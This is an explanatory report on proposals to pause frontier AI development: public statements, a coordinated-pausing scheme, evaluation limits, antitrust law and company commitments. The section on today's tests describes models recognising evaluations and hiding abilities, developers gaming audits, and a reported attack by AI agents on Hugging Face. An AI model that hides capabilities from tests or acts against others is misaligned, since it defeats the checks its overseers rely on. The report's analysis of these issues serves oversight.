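On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The *Statement on AI Risk* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Amodei among the signatories, along with AI pioneers Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, which avoided the pause letter's problem of false names.

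The organisers wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks, and to create common knowledge that many experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. In a stag hunt, a company has more reason to trust a rival to stop if that rival has publicly admitted the danger.

But the admission is weak evidence of what a rival will do. The signatories did not promise to stop, slow down or submit to inspection, so nothing their companies did later could break the agreement. The same three executives had also just declined to support a pause, though they agreed with its supporters that the danger was real.

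The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked on the day of publication whether the warning was a marketing ploy. A company that says its technology is as dangerous as nuclear war is also advertising that technology's power, and it gives up nothing by issuing the warning. That suspicion is reasonable for executives, but marketing does not explain why professors who study pandemics and climate change signed. Hassabis later said he signed because credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk, though he would have liked another sentence about AI's benefits.

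Campaigners still complain that AI developers give warnings without making commitments. After Anthropic published an essay in June 2026 on AI that builds its own successors, ControlAI criticised the company in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*. It quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had answered a television interviewer's question about slowing down with "We're going to keep building it."

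### A prohibition with conditions

The Future of Life Institute issued a third appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

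These conditions tied the end of the halt to safety and public support, whereas the 2023 letter had named a number of months. But the statement did not specify who would measure the scientific consensus, how much public support was enough, or how anyone would recognise that a training run was about to produce superintelligence, which is harder to define in advance than "more powerful than GPT-4".

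Even the signatories described the proposal differently. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Russell said it only required adequate safety measures and was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to the institute's announcement (Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). If safety could be achieved soon, Russell's version might cause little delay, while a ban that also waited for public approval could last much longer.

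The list of supporters was much more varied than in 2023. It included Hinton and Bengio, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. By August 2026 it had 134,015 signatures.

The forum post *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* argued that Musk, Hassabis and Amodei should sign the statement because each had said that he would slow down if he could or that he wished for more time. Executives usually reply that rivals would not stop, but a prohibition enforced on everyone would remove that problem. The prohibition would also constrain them far more than the extinction statement did, because scientists and the public would decide when their companies could resume.

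### Effects on debate and on development

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat extinction risk as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| **End of the halt** | After six months or more | No halt requested | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
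| **Signatories** | 31,810, without the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Hundreds of experts and executives, including those three heads | 134,015 by August 2026, from across politics, religion and science |
| **Effect on debate** | Wide coverage, and a reference point for later arguments | Leading developers publicly acknowledged the risk | A broader coalition against unchecked development |
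| **Known effect on development** | None | None | None |

Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause. His main goal was to make people feel safe asking whether AI development should slow down, and he counted Senate hearings and politicians' new willingness to ask questions among the results. He may be right, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also just shown millions of people what AI could do, so the hearings might well have happened without the letter. The clearest evidence of the letter's influence is the institute's report that UNESCO used the letter to press governments for faster progress on its global AI ethics principles.

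The attention may also have done some harm. Thezvi declined to sign the pause letter but was glad that it existed, a reaction he called a mistake in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He thinks the letter weakened the extinction statement and let opponents mock anyone who worries about advanced AI by claiming they must have wanted a pause in 2023. Later campaigners have been careful to avoid that association. Employees of several developers published a joint letter in July 2026 that did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

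The appeals may still have influenced executives, since years of argument can make an idea easier to accept. But Amodei, who has explained his change of mind in detail, attributes it to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He mentions the 2023 proposal only to say that it came too early.

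## A scheme for pausing when a model fails a safety test

Six months after the pause letter, Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and keep working until one failed. The company that built that model would then stop certain work, and so would its rivals. Alaga and Schuett were both at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

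Amodei's objection that a pause in 2023 would have come too early is weaker against this scheme, because researchers would begin the pause with a dangerous model to study. Alaga and Schuett see this as a large part of the scheme's appeal. GPT-4 would probably not have triggered a pause. ARC Evals, a testing group, examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's early Claude models and concluded that the versions it saw did not have the dangerous abilities it was looking for.

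### The five steps

1. Developers or outside testers run dangerous capability evaluations on every frontier model. They might check whether it can find security holes in software, manipulate people or help someone develop a biological weapon. A model fails by being too good at such things.
2. The developer of a model that fails pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
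4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, finds out why the model failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work restarts once the model reaches a safety threshold.

During the pause, the developer halts training of the failed model, including fine-tuning (later training that adjusts its behaviour), and postpones any scheduled runs. It does not release the model, and it restricts customers' access to any similar models they already use. It also stops publishing related research, which could help others build a model with the same abilities. The paper tentatively favours stopping the research itself as well. Rivals apply the same restrictions to any of their models that resemble the failed one.

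A developer can only restrict access to a model it still controls. Once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), anyone can run a copy, so participants would have to give up releasing frontier models openly.

Alaga and Schuett want developers to stop training the model as well as withhold it, because more training would probably make a dangerous model more dangerous. Withholding the model while continuing to train it would be much cheaper for developers, but a model can also do harm before release if someone steals it or the company uses it internally.

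During the pause, the developer isolates the model, works out what went wrong and retrains it to behave more safely. It can also plan a restricted release, for example to a few users at first. The authors suggest that the model should have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed before the pause ends.

### Who would run it

The paper describes four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to stop and restart work.

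| Version | Who tests | Who enforces | Who decides on restarting | Authors' view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Developers, outside testers or both | Nobody formally; public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself | Easiest to achieve, but only a stopgap |
| **Pausing agreement** | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together | Better than voluntary pausing, but developers may not sign |
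| **Mutual auditor** | One auditor for all the developers | The auditor | The auditor | Close to the best balance |
| **Legal requirement** | An outside auditor | A regulator, which can investigate and impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice | The eventual goal, but slow to arrive |

Alaga and Schuett weigh how much good each version would do against how likely it is to happen. A legal requirement would secure the most compliance and is the only version in which a democratic government takes part in the decision. But new laws take time, companies may lobby to weaken them, and regulators may choose not to enforce them.

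The two contractual versions could start sooner. The authors think both are about equally feasible but prefer the mutual auditor because it would do more good. All the developers would face the same tests and thresholds. An outside auditor also has less incentive than a developer to conclude that a model is safe, and its access to the models would let it check, at least partly, that paused work had stopped. A pausing agreement would leave rivals to police one another. Felstead (2025) also thinks it would carry a considerable antitrust risk, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*.

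The auditor would still depend on the companies' consent. A pause could cost a developer billions of dollars, and the authors admit that a developer might refuse to join even if it trusted the auditor, the tests were objective and its main competitors took part. A company that has joined can also break its contract and pay the damages, though penalties tied to revenue would make this more expensive.

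The industry may not keep to one auditor either. Testing frontier models is paid work, so other firms will want to do it, and developers can choose whichever is most lenient. The paper allows for several auditors, and a failure reported by any of them would start a pause, but it acknowledges that they would struggle to agree on a danger threshold. They might then compete for clients by relaxing their standards, much as developers compete by cutting corners on safety. A government could prevent this by licensing auditors, but the scheme would then be close to a legal requirement.

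### How much support the idea had

As evidence of support, Alaga and Schuett cite a survey that Schuett had conducted with other colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). They invited 92 experts in April and May 2023, and 51 replied. Of these, 93% agreed that developers should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". The average answer was 1.6 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Employees of AI developers averaged 1.4 and everyone else 1.9, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample.

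The researchers chose whom to invite and acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew. They did not ask respondents to explain their answers. They also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement across the survey. For example, two people can both support a pause at "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities but disagree about which models have them.

The question also covered only what a developer should do about its own model, which is step 2, and not whether rivals should stop as well. Answers to two other questions, which come closer to step 3, differed sharply. Respondents strongly supported reporting accidents and near misses to governments and other developers, with an average of 1.7. But notifying other developers before releasing a powerful model scored 0.4, the lowest of all 50 proposals. News of a failed test is more like an accident report than a release notice,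 so experts might well support sharing it, but it is unknown whether they would want the recipients to stop work.

### One failure and three developers

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have hired the same auditor. The auditor tests each new model on 20 simulated company networks, and a model that breaks into 10 or more fails. Alder's half-trained model breaks into 10. The figures are invented.

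Alder complains that its model was unlucky, and it may be right. A model with a 45% chance of breaking into each network is below the line on average, but if the attempts are independent, it will still get into at least 10 of the 20 about 41% of the time. A model with a 55% chance is over the line but will pass about 25% of the time. False alarms also become more likely as more developers are tested, because one failure affects everyone. If all three developers submit a model with the 45% rate, the chance that at least one fails is 79%.

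A longer test would help, because with 200 networks and a threshold of 100, the 45% model would fail only about 9% of the time. But the auditor would still have to decide where to set the threshold and how much help to give the model. Alder's model might have got into 14 networks with better hacking tools and only six with worse ones.

Alder accepts the result and stops training. It also sells an older model with the same basic design. If the older model counts as "similar", Alder has to restrict its customers' access to a product that might have passed the test.

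The auditor then notifies the other two. Birch is training a model as large as Alder's, but on different data. Cedar's model is half the size of Alder's, but has been trained on much the same computer code. Only Birch has to stop if similarity means size, and only Cedar if it means training data. Alaga and Schuett mention both criteria, along with design and computing power, but leave the choice to later research. The auditor could test both models instead, which would be fairer, but a half-trained model that passes may fail after more training.

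During the investigation, Alder trains its model to refuse requests for help with hacking. That may be an adequate precaution against ordinary customers, but it offers less protection against a thief who copies the model and trains the refusals away, or against a model that breaks into networks without being asked. The auditor has to decide which of these dangers the precautions must cover. Alder may also find that no existing technique is good enough, and then nobody can say when the pause will end.

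Suppose instead that the retrained model gets into only three networks, below a restart threshold of five. The auditor still has to judge whether the model has lost the ability or merely stopped showing it. Birch also wants to restart, because its model never failed. If the auditor agrees, Alder may lose its lead, but if the auditor refuses, Birch has to wait for a competitor to repair its model. Alaga and Schuett expect such disputes and think that whoever decides them will need some discretion, but they also expect developers to be wary of an auditor with that much discretion.

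### How companies could defeat it

Alaga and Schuett worry that a company could trigger a pause for commercial reasons, either to catch up if it has fallen behind or to hold back its rivals if it leads. Which company would benefit depends largely on how "similar" is defined. If only the largest models have to stop, a laggard with a smaller model can keep working, whereas the leader keeps its lead if everyone has to stop. Alaga and Schuett suggest transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers, since a faked failure would probably involve several teams and be hard to keep secret.

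Developers have a more obvious motive to avoid failing. They could write easy tests if they run the testing themselves, or train a model to pass the tests without making it any safer. Private test questions and long tests with human participants would make this harder. A company could also release a different model from the one the auditor examined. The GPT-4 that OpenAI released, for example, differed from the version outsiders had tested. An auditor can detect a switch by comparing the two models' answers to a secret set of questions, but would have to repeat the check because developers often update models after release.

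The paper warns that under voluntary pausing, a single developer outside the scheme might be enough to cause severe harm. The same is true of the two contractual versions, which also don't bind companies that stay out. A law can bind every developer in one country, but not those abroad. The authors thought fears of China catching up were overblown, partly because they expected American pauses to be short. But their scheme ends a pause when a model is safe enough, so there is no guarantee that pauses will be short.

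Even if all developers comply with a pause, they may keep improving their methods on small models and apply all the improvements at once when it ends, producing a sudden jump in ability. Safety work could add to the jump, because some safety techniques also make models more capable. The proposed limit on data and computing power for safety work during a pause would reduce the problem but also slow the research that the pause is for.

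Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they had no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits. One plausible benefit is that developers would have a reason to share safety methods, because a rival's failure would interrupt their own work.

### Whether today's tests could start and end a pause

In 2023 the authors knew of ready-made tests for only one kind of dangerous behaviour, a model's attempts to gain power. Developers and researchers now have many more tests, but they have not agreed on which results should lead a developer to stop work. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), companies' own thresholds are still mostly qualitative or based on a model's capabilities.

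A precise threshold also has drawbacks. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines, meaning fixed limits that trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less closely it matches the danger people worry about. The test in the example has this problem because it counts break-ins to simulated networks, while the worry is about attacks on real ones. Another participant called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Companies have less room to dispute a fixed number than an auditor's judgement, but a fixed number may stop the wrong model.

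Many tests are also too easy. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds that they often examine tasks far below the level of a catastrophe. For example, OpenAI's illustrative tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons check whether a model is still in the company's "low" risk category. Low scores on such a test can be reassuring, but once most new models get nearly full marks, the test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a slightly worrying model from a very dangerous one. An auditor that used it to trigger pauses would have to stop almost every new model.

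Auditors therefore need to keep writing harder tests. These can be risky, because finding out whether a model can do something dangerous requires getting it to try. Alaga and Schuett compare some tests to gain-of-function research, which includes the experiments that led to the 2012 halt to some influenza research.

Models' ability to recognise tests creates a different problem. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each scored higher than their company's older ones.

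The researchers asked models directly, so these scores do not show that models notice tests unprompted or behave differently when they do. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) adds that an overall recognition rate predicts behaviour poorly, because different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

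A model that knows it is being tested can hide an ability, but it usually cannot show one it lacks unless it finds a way to cheat. This knowledge therefore makes a pass less trustworthy than a failure, and a failed capability test is still a reasonable trigger for a pause. Failures on tests of how a model chooses to behave are less reliable because, as Li and colleagues point out, the model may misbehave because it can tell that a simulation has no real consequences.

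Ending the pause is harder. Developers can restart only when the model passes, and by then its maker has spent weeks or months training it to do better on tests of this kind. A pass may mean that the model is safer or that it has become better at recognising tests.

An auditor could investigate by looking inside the model. Researchers have altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test in some models and found that safety-related behaviour changed. If suppressing those signals made a retrained model dangerous again, work should not restart. But outside researchers usually cannot make such changes to the leading companies' closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but Felstead notes that they examined only models that were already public. A mutual auditor would need much deeper access, and before release.

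Before allowing a restart, the auditor could also require safeguards that work even if the test result is wrong, such as isolating the model and limiting who can use it. These might be enough to let Alder resume studying its model or offer it to a few approved customers, but they would give Birch and Cedar little assurance that their next, larger models were safe to train.

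## Whether competitors may lawfully agree to pause

Developers that agree to pause might be breaking the law, even if the auditor they hire could reliably tell when a model was safe enough for work to restart. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute the worst violations as crimes, and customers who win a lawsuit recover three times their losses. The usual targets are cartels, in which rivals agree to charge more or sell less, and developers that agree to pause are also agreeing to sell less, at least for a time.

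### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 applies only when two or more independent companies agree on something, so a developer that pauses alone does not violate it. Several developers can also pause in the same week after watching one another, as long as each makes its own decision. But an agreement doesn't have to be written down, and courts can infer one from circumstances, for example if rivals meet privately and then all do something that would have been bad business for any of them alone.

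A coordinated pause is an agreement almost by definition. Publicly offering to pause if others do can also create legal risk under competition law. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that law alongside the Justice Department, took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, after its chief executive signaled on a call with stock analysts that he would end a price war if his only rival did too. Anthropic said in June 2026, in a statement quoted by Felstead, that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so. That statement is similarly conditional, though it concerns safety and not prices.

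On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed a proposed class action against the companies behind those products over an alleged agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the agreement largely took shape on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the heads of the other three companies publicly endorsed it. They accept that any company may choose on its own to slow down, but argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

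The plaintiffs need better evidence of an agreement, because endorsing an essay is not a promise to develop at any particular speed. They also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers claimed that Google's default-search deals had held back innovation. The judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would similarly have to show which better models they missed. A signed pause agreement that named the delayed models and their dates would make both points much easier to prove.

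### Why a joint pause may be illegal in itself

Once a plaintiff has proved an agreement, courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se (in themselves) and refuse to hear any justification. Agreements to limit output are also illegal per se, because scarcity raises prices just as price-fixing does. A pause could be treated the same way. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that even an agreement to slow down could count as a restriction on output or innovation.

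Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's statement in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that output limits are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". In that case, the association that runs American college sport had restricted how many football games its members could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason instead of automatically condemning the restrictions under the per se rule, because teams have to agree on some things for there to be any games to sell. It still struck the restrictions down. AI companies would find it hard to use the same argument to escape the per se rule, since each can build and sell a model without its rivals' help. They might argue that customers will not trust powerful models without common safety standards, but that is a better defence of the standards than of a halt.

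*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a more serious obstacle. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not have to decide whether the danger was real, because Congress had already chosen competition, and so many products can be dangerous that an exception for them would undo the law.

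The precedent is a problem for a pause because it rejects the central argument for one, that competition is making the product unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought the product. A pause that starts with a failed test and ends when the model is repaired is also narrower than a permanent ban on discussing fees. But nobody can be sure a court would accept either distinction.

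### A credible pause is easier to prosecute

Felstead applies these rules to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Voluntary pausing carries little legal risk, because there is no agreement. A pausing agreement carries the most risk and might be illegal per se. The mutual auditor falls in between, because separate contracts between each developer and the auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test still stops another company's work. A legal requirement to pause largely avoids the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

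Developers will trust each other more to pause if they have made firm commitments, have to report failed tests, can check that work has stopped and will penalise anyone who cheats. Felstead points out that a plaintiff could use each of these measures as evidence of an agreement and its terms. Companies could lower the legal risk by keeping their promises vague, but a vague promise gives rivals little reason to stop.

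One of two recent rulings on hotel prices described by Legal 500 suggests that hiring a common auditor may not protect developers much. In July 2026 a federal appeals court revived a claim that casino hotels in Atlantic City had fixed room rates through shared pricing software. The court relied on allegations that each casino knew its rivals were supplying private data, and that the casinos mostly followed the software's recommendations even when this went against their individual interests. Developers that sent private test results to one auditor and stopped profitable work when it told them to would be in a rather similar position. However, in 2025 the appeals court that covers California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels.

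A company's lawyers might advise against a pause even if they expected to win in court. Felstead notes that they would have to consider years of litigation, class actions and lawsuits by state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials decide not to.

### The view that safety cooperation is already lawful

Many competition lawyers think these fears are exaggerated. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division under President Biden, says that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

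Most of the specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but thought official guidance would help. The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked them about slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. One replied that the rule of reason could handle the legitimate cooperation developers need now. Another cited the engineers' case and doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against lost competition. The panel was small and the Chamber chose its members, so it is better evidence of the range of opinion than of what most lawyers think.

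The optimists' view is well supported when companies exchange test methods, warn each other about security holes or study the same failure together. None of this requires a company to hold back a product. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Mondaq calls that statement a useful model for AI safety work, but cautions that it may not cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases.

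Given this distinction, OpenAI can consistently believe that its safety talks with rivals are lawful and be unsure whether a coordinated slowdown would be. In September 2026, the company asked members of Congress whether coordinating an industry-wide slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To 'Pace' AI Development*, which cites a Wired report. Yet Altman said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption before addressing safety, according to Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. The company's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks appeared to be about safety work and not a joint halt, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

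*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulation and an antitrust exemption together (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, then in charge of the Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law could allow developers to coordinate on safety, and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Neither remark settles whether rivals may agree to slow down.

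### When car makers slowed down together

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over an alleged slowdown in developing pollution controls. The companies had been working together on Los Angeles's severe smog problem since the 1950s, and in 1955 they had agreed to share their pollution-control patents without charging royalties. The Justice Department alleged that they were using this apparently public-spirited arrangement to make sure that none of them gained an advantage from cleaner cars, so that none would have to spend heavily to keep up with the others.

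According to the complaint, the companies agreed in 1961 to delay a device that recycled engine fumes. They could have installed it nationwide for the 1962 model year but waited until 1963 outside California. In 1964 they allegedly agreed to tell California officials that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which made exhaust controls compulsory on 1966 models. The car makers then announced that they could meet the earlier date with their own equipment.

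The companies denied wrongdoing and settled later in 1969, so the allegations never went to trial. The settlement barred them from conspiring to hold back pollution controls and limited the joint statements they could make to regulators.

A pause is easier to justify than what the car makers allegedly did, because AI developers would be delaying the product that creates the danger rather than the remedy. But developers could repeat the car makers' conduct during a pause by agreeing on the same modest safeguards, so that none of them lost business to a more careful rival. The California dispute also shows how much regulators can depend on an industry's own account of what is technically possible. Independent manufacturers disproved the claim about exhaust controls by building them. Without access to a paused model, an outsider would find it harder to prove that the model was ready for release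 or that better safeguards were available.

### How a pause could shelter a cartel

Competition lawyers are wary of a pause partly because members of a price-fixing cartel face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies in the two-company game. Antitrust law deliberately makes it harder for cartel members to cooperate, because customers benefit when cartels collapse. Inspections and penalties that would keep companies in a safety pause would also keep them in a cartel.

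If every serious rival joined, a pause could be profitable. Developers would save the cost of the postponed training runs while subscribers went on paying for existing models. The companies might therefore prolong the pause after the danger had passed.

Smaller developers also worry about who would write the rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write them "behind an antitrust waiver". According to *The "Safety" Cartel*, published in the commentator's newsletter AI Central, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. For example, leading companies could choose a test that their own models had already passed but that a newcomer could not afford to run. Ferguson has a similar suspicion, and critics accuse Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators.

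These worries are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they do not show that developers are insincere about the danger. A pause would look less like a cartel if an outsider decided when it began and ended, any developer could join on the same public terms, and the companies never discussed prices or customers. Mondaq gives similar advice on safety collaborations, but it also tells companies to keep making decisions independently, which they could not do under a binding pause.

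### Possible routes to a lawful pause

By September 2026, the idea with the most support in Congress was a narrow exemption proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. It would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber or biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal from them, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Other options range from official guidance to a law ordering developers to stop.

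| Route | Sharing safety information | Agreeing to stop work | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency guidance** | Covered | Only if the agencies include it | None directly |
| **Cooperative research statute** | Covered within a joint project | Not covered | Damages limited to actual losses |
| **Defense Production Act agreement** | Covered if the government approves | Possibly covered | A defence for companies that keep to the approved terms |
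| **Banks–Schiff exemption** | Covered for the listed threats | Not covered, as reported | Depends on the final text |
| **Statutory duty to stop** | Depends on the law | No agreement needed | Strong for anything the law requires |

Guidance would be the quickest option. In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the government's general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department and FTC opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026 and were still working on the update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead would like new guidelines to explain when a pause would qualify for the rule of reason. Companies can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue. But neither guidelines nor letters bind the courts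 or stop customers or states from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the government, it also limits damages to actual losses instead of three times that amount. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection. The act generally does not cover agreements that restrict what the members research outside the project. It could therefore protect a joint alignment laboratory run by several developers, but not an agreement among them to stop training new models.

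The Defense Production Act might cover a pause. It allows the president to approve voluntary agreements among companies when conditions may directly threaten national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve the agreement's purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. That agreement is an imperfect precedent because it was meant to increase supply, while a pause would hold products back. A pause agreement would also need approval from the president, who has rejected a slowdown.

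Congress could give a new exemption any scope it chose, but the Banks–Schiff proposal, as reported, covers information and not the pace of development. Amodei himself asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Companies could use such a waiver to discuss a pause, but might still need permission to carry it out. The proposal's progress is also uncertain. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers were still negotiating that bill's final text at the start of December.

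Felstead thinks a law requiring every developer to halt above a certain level of capability would be the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. Developers would then have no need to agree among themselves. Companies that are afraid to promise each other a pause can jointly ask Congress to impose one, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint petitions to the government from antitrust claims. Amodei moved in this direction on 30 November, when he argued that only legislation could ensure widespread compliance, as reported in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

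The main bills that Congress was discussing did not go that far. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described Senate talks on a duty to take reasonable precautions, government audits and a way for the government to block the release of unsafe models, with federal courts involved. Blocking a release could keep a dangerous model off the market while its developer continued training the next one. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan was revising her FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lau and colleagues describe no duty to stop in the revised version.

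### The European position

An American exemption would not protect developers from European Union law, which applies to foreign companies whose agreements affect competition in the EU. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pause on training could fit almost all of that description. The European Commission can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

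In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler to hold back technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies could clean the exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete on doing so. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. As in the American case, the companies had restricted competition over making a product cleaner, so there is reason to watch what developers agree about safeguards during a pause.

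But Article 101 has a written exception, which gives developers an argument they lack under the Sherman Act. An agreement is allowed if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop making and importing their least efficient washing machines. It counted the benefits to society from lower pollution as well as the savings on customers' electricity bills.

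The same reasoning could support a pause limited to models that had failed a safety test. The Commission's 2023 guidelines put more weight on benefits to the customers whom an agreement affects, but those customers would also gain from avoiding a catastrophe. That gain would be hard to prove because nobody can calculate how much risk six months without a new model would remove, whereas officials could calculate how much electricity a better washing machine would save. Developers would also have to show that enough competition remained, which would be hardest if every frontier developer joined the pause and it covered all their new models.

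## What developers promised, and what became of the promises

A company can promise the public or a government that it will stop under certain conditions without agreeing on anything with its rivals, which avoids most of the antitrust problem. AI developers have made written safety promises since 2018, but only some included a duty to stop.

| Promise | Duty to stop | Who could check |
|---|---|---|
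| **OpenAI's charter, 2018** | Stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to success, and help it | OpenAI |
| **White House commitments, 2023** | None | Anyone, from what companies chose to publish |
| **Frontier Model Forum, 2023** | None | Its members |
| **Anthropic's policy, 2023 to February 2026** | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Mainly Anthropic's staff and board |
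| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's own thresholds | Outsiders, as far as the company was open with them |
| **Anthropic's policy from February 2026** | Delay work if Anthropic has a clear lead, or to match close rivals that are all demonstrably safe | Staff and board, with outside reviewers for some matters |
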